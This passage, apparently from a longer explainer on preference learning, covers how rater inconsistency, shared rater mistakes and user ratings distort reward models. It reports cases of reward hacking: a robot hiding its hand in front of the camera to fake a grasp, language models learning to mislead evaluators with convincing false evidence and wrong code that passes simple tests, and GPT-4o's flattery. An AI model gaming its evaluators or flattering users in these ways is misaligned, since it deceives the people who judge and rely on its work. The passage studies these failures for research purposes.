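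Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the overall ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more inconsistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points lower for harm, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The researchers did not establish whether filtering would improve a reward model.

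*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual practice of discarding labels that disagree with a model. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the group's labels that disagree with a general reward model, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. This method has the opposite weakness, because it also keeps group members' mistakes when they disagree with the general model.

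A safer filter would use evidence about the label itself, such as a failed attention check, a factual error that a search exposes, or a rater who reverses their own clear choices. Agreement with other judges is also reasonable evidence when the question is whether a robot put the cube in the right bowl, but it is much weaker when the question is whether an answer is too long.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

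A reward model can also predict how much people will disagree, but ordinary models do this badly. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary model on HelpSteer2 scores from 1 to 5, combined across raters. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 between the two answers' scores when raters agreed on the winner, and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores were better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise uses the share of raters who prefer each answer instead of a single winner.

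One version gives each answer an average score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers. An average gap of 1 with both standard deviations at 1 gives a probability of 76%, and so does a gap of 2 with both at 2.

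To solve this, they also ask whether each answer clears two fixed standards of quality. Suppose the standards are −1 and 1, and 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower one and 50% above the higher one. In a normal distribution, the lower standard is then one standard deviation below the average and the higher standard is at the average, so the average score is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. The researchers report better reward models and better policies on four datasets with divided raters, though they generated the extra quality labels with other reward models and language models instead of collecting them from people.

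A team can use the predicted spread of ratings to see disagreement that an average obscures, but not to identify the groups who disagree or decide between them. In the table-laying example, the model could predict that opinions on both attempts vary widely, but this would not show that the people who like one attempt dislike the other.

Raters can also reveal a disagreement only if they see behaviour that differs in the relevant way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they preferred in chatbot answers. The 21 language models they tested mostly produced answers with similar values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values, but instructing a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.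 An agent that always lays the table quickly would cause the same problem, because no rater could show a preference for a careful attempt.

### Separate questions and the choice of raters

Having raters judge on named axes, as in Freeform Preference Learning, removes some conflicts because each question is narrower. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Raters who disagree about which attempt at laying a table was better would probably agree about which was faster. But named axes do not help when raters disagree within a single axis, for example over which of two answers is more polite.

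The choice of raters also affects the final evaluation. Jha ranked six language models by their MultiPref win rates and got the same order from the experts' labels as from the crowdworkers'. But the gap between two models' win rates typically changed by 2.6 percentage points from one group to the other. If a new policy beats the old one by less than about four points, a different group of raters could plausibly reverse the result.

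## What happens when raters share the same mistake?

Random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but when most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as if it were a preference. New judgements can correct an agent that exploits a flaw in the reward model, because raters dislike the resulting behaviour. If the agent instead exploits the raters' shared mistake, they approve of the behaviour and their new judgements reinforce it.

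### Why agreement proves little

A majority vote of three raters corrects most mistakes only if the raters make them independently. If all three misjudge the same 10% of pairs, the majority is wrong on that 10%, even though the raters agree perfectly.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, express the effect of a shared bias on the labels as

$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta$$

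where $p_0$ is the probability that an unbiased rater prefers an answer, $f$ is the fraction of judgements made under biasing conditions, and $\delta$ is how far those conditions shift the probability. If 20% of judgements shift by 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, so collecting more only measures the 53% more precisely.

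They worry that distressed or overworked raters may come to favour emotional reassurance, but they have not yet tested this hypothesis on raters. The formula, however, applies to any shared bias.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had evaluators judge whether computer programs were correct. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with the truth. If the evaluators had erred independently, their verdicts would have had a correlation of about $0.49^2=0.24$ with each other. Most of their agreement therefore came from something other than correctness. A likely source is how they checked the programs, usually by running a few simple tests. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed two simple tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct.

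### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Atari games keep a score, so Ibarz and colleagues could compare that score with the reward their model had learned from human contractors. The two did not match in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pong* and *Breakout*, the same three games in which human labels produced clearly worse agents than simulated labels did.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors punished deaths, which don't reduce the score. This dislike of dying is reasonable, but it can make an agent passive. Suppose a jump has a 20% chance of reaching a key worth 1 and otherwise kills the character. With no penalty for death, the average reward for trying the jump is 0.2. With a penalty of 0.5, it is $0.2-0.8\times0.5=-0.2$, so the agent does better by standing still.

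In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

Some of these mistakes may have come from the instructions. The Atari guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors treats deaths as bad, and its advice for *Breakout* begins with hitting the ball. Ibarz and colleagues gave similar instructions. If they reused the whole guide, every contractor started with the same bias. The contractors probably brought their preference in *Pong* themselves, because the guide's advice for that game mentions only winning and losing points.

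The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This might have helped in games where rewards are rare, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated useless behaviour. A plausible explanation is that the reward model received only four frames at a time, so it could repeatedly reward the agent for walking towards a ladder it never climbed.

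Rewarding behaviour that helps an agent reach its goal can also work well. In *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. Christiano and colleagues' contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their judgements outperformed one trained on the true score. The researchers also asked contractors to prefer clips in which a simulated robot called Ant stood upright, and to break ties by its speed to the right. With these instructions, human labels worked significantly better than simulated ones.

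One difference is whether the means competes with the end. Standing upright makes running easier, and gaining on a car leads to overtaking it. But in *Pong*, winning a point ends the rally and so interrupts the run of hits.

The experiments with human labels used one training run per game and label schedule, so no single game is strong evidence. But the simulated rater cannot make these mistakes, because its labels come from the game's score. Experiments that rely on it leave out this source of failure and may make the method look more reliable than it is with people.

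Some shared limitations do little harm. In *Q\*bert*, where the player changes the colour of tiles by jumping on them, the contractors did not distinguish between changing one tile and changing two when labelling short clips. The learned reward still followed the score well over 1,000 steps.

### Penalising a necessary step back

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the DeepMind team warns about short-sighted agents. This problem could arise if most raters mistakenly mark a necessary step as regression, because the agent may then learn to avoid that step.

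Suppose the instruction is to put the orange duck on a shelf, but two toys already fill the shelf. The agent has to take them off first. To a rater, a toy landing on the floor looks like a mistake, so each one earns a negative mark. If every mark changes the utility by 1, the agent's options are:

| What the agent does | Utility changes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the shelf, picks up the duck and puts it there | −1, −1, +1, +1 | 0 |
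| Picks up the duck and stops | +1 | 1 |
| Clears the shelf and finishes, if raters leave the clearing unmarked | 0, 0, +1, +1 | 2 |

With the negative marks, the agent earns the most reward by standing in front of the full shelf holding the duck. Looking further ahead does not help, because stopping gives a higher total reward over the whole episode. More raters would not help either if they all saw a mess.

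To fix this, the team proposes collecting judgements of longer interactions. A rater who gave one judgement on the whole attempt would see the duck on the shelf and approve of everything that led to it.

The drawback of collecting one judgement per instruction is sparser feedback. Each judgement would cover about 280 steps instead of 80, and the reward model would have to learn which of those steps mattered. The agent would also need a longer horizon, since its discount makes such distant rewards almost worthless.

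The π\*0.6 robots show that one success label per attempt can be enough, but they practised a few tasks hundreds of times, while people in the Playhouse asked for many different things. An easier option may be to keep the marks and tell raters, who worked from recordings, to look ahead before marking an apparent mistake. The DeepMind team did not report how often agents were short-sighted, so it is unclear how much a remedy would help.

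### Judging by appearances

Raters can also agree because they all see the same misleading picture. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied Christiano and colleagues' paper, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Anyone watching through that camera could have made the same mistake. Adding thick white lines to the scene solved the problem by helping people judge depth.

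Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could have a similar effect in language models. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters by imitation, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They then trained both models further with RL and asked people to judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them which version had produced each answer.

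For question-answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers. They saw the passage, about 5,000 tokens long, and the model's argument for its choice. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained two reward models for question-answering on human judgements. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. These tests imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

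| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RL | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from the Chatbot Arena website | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

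Approval rose in all three experiments, but the models became barely more accurate. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing between the two answers.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the model's output after RL, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Laziness does not explain it either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the RL model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

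The models had become better at passing the checks people used. The question-answering model made its false evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programming model wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests despite being wrong. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the imitation model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the imitation model's mistake.

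Models trained with true correctness as the reward became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, not RL itself. The size of the effect may differ for stronger models or for evaluators with more time.

These results also cast doubt on a common test for over-optimisation, asking people whether the new policy is better. If the evaluators make the same mistakes as the raters, their approval can rise while quality stays the same.

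### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the flattery. Changes to memory and training data may also have contributed. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated these causes, so the episode does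 not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as the ratings. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Its release process had no test for flattery. Afterwards the company promised to add one, and to block releases over problems with behaviour even when user tests looked good.

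In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with the user in three sets of human preferences. The preferred and rejected answers most often tied, but the preferred answer agreed more strongly more often than the rejected one did, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right, so it was not simply a preference for flattery.

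The exceptions depended on who judged and how. Chatbot Arena collects people's votes on answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

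RL can turn a modest bias in raters' judgements into a large bias in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that RL with a KL penalty makes a policy agree with a false claim more often exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for the starting policy's agreeing answers than for its other answers, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. For example, if 55% of raters prefer agreement, a Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)=0.2$. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of $e^2=7.4$, so a policy that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time. The damage is smaller if the starting policy rarely agrees with false claims, since one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%.

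Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. In this example, subtracting 0.2 from the reward for every agreeing answer would bring the rate back to 30%. A team can penalize only a bias it already knows about, and it must be able to detect both the false claim and the agreement.

### Giving raters better evidence

The white lines in the grasping task worked because they gave the raters the information they lacked. Search engines and other tools likewise made human checks of the labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* much more useful.

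A tool helps raters less if the agent has learned to pass the checks they make with it. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the code and were still misled. Being able to run it may have prevented some errors, but the experiment had no comparison group without that ability.

Language models could help raters by suggesting harder tests, criticising an answer or arguing against it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate helps when AI supplies the feedback, but this is only indirect evidence about whether it helps human raters.

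Replacing people with an AI judge can introduce a new shared mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so other instructions may do less harm.

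Automatic detectors also need realistic tests. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on programs from the model trained with ordinary RL, it did little better than chance.

A more direct check is to have experts judge a small sample without a time limit, or to include tasks with known answers. The team can then measure how often its ordinary raters accept wrong outputs before and after RL. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, that rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, even though the models looked better when judged only by rater approval.
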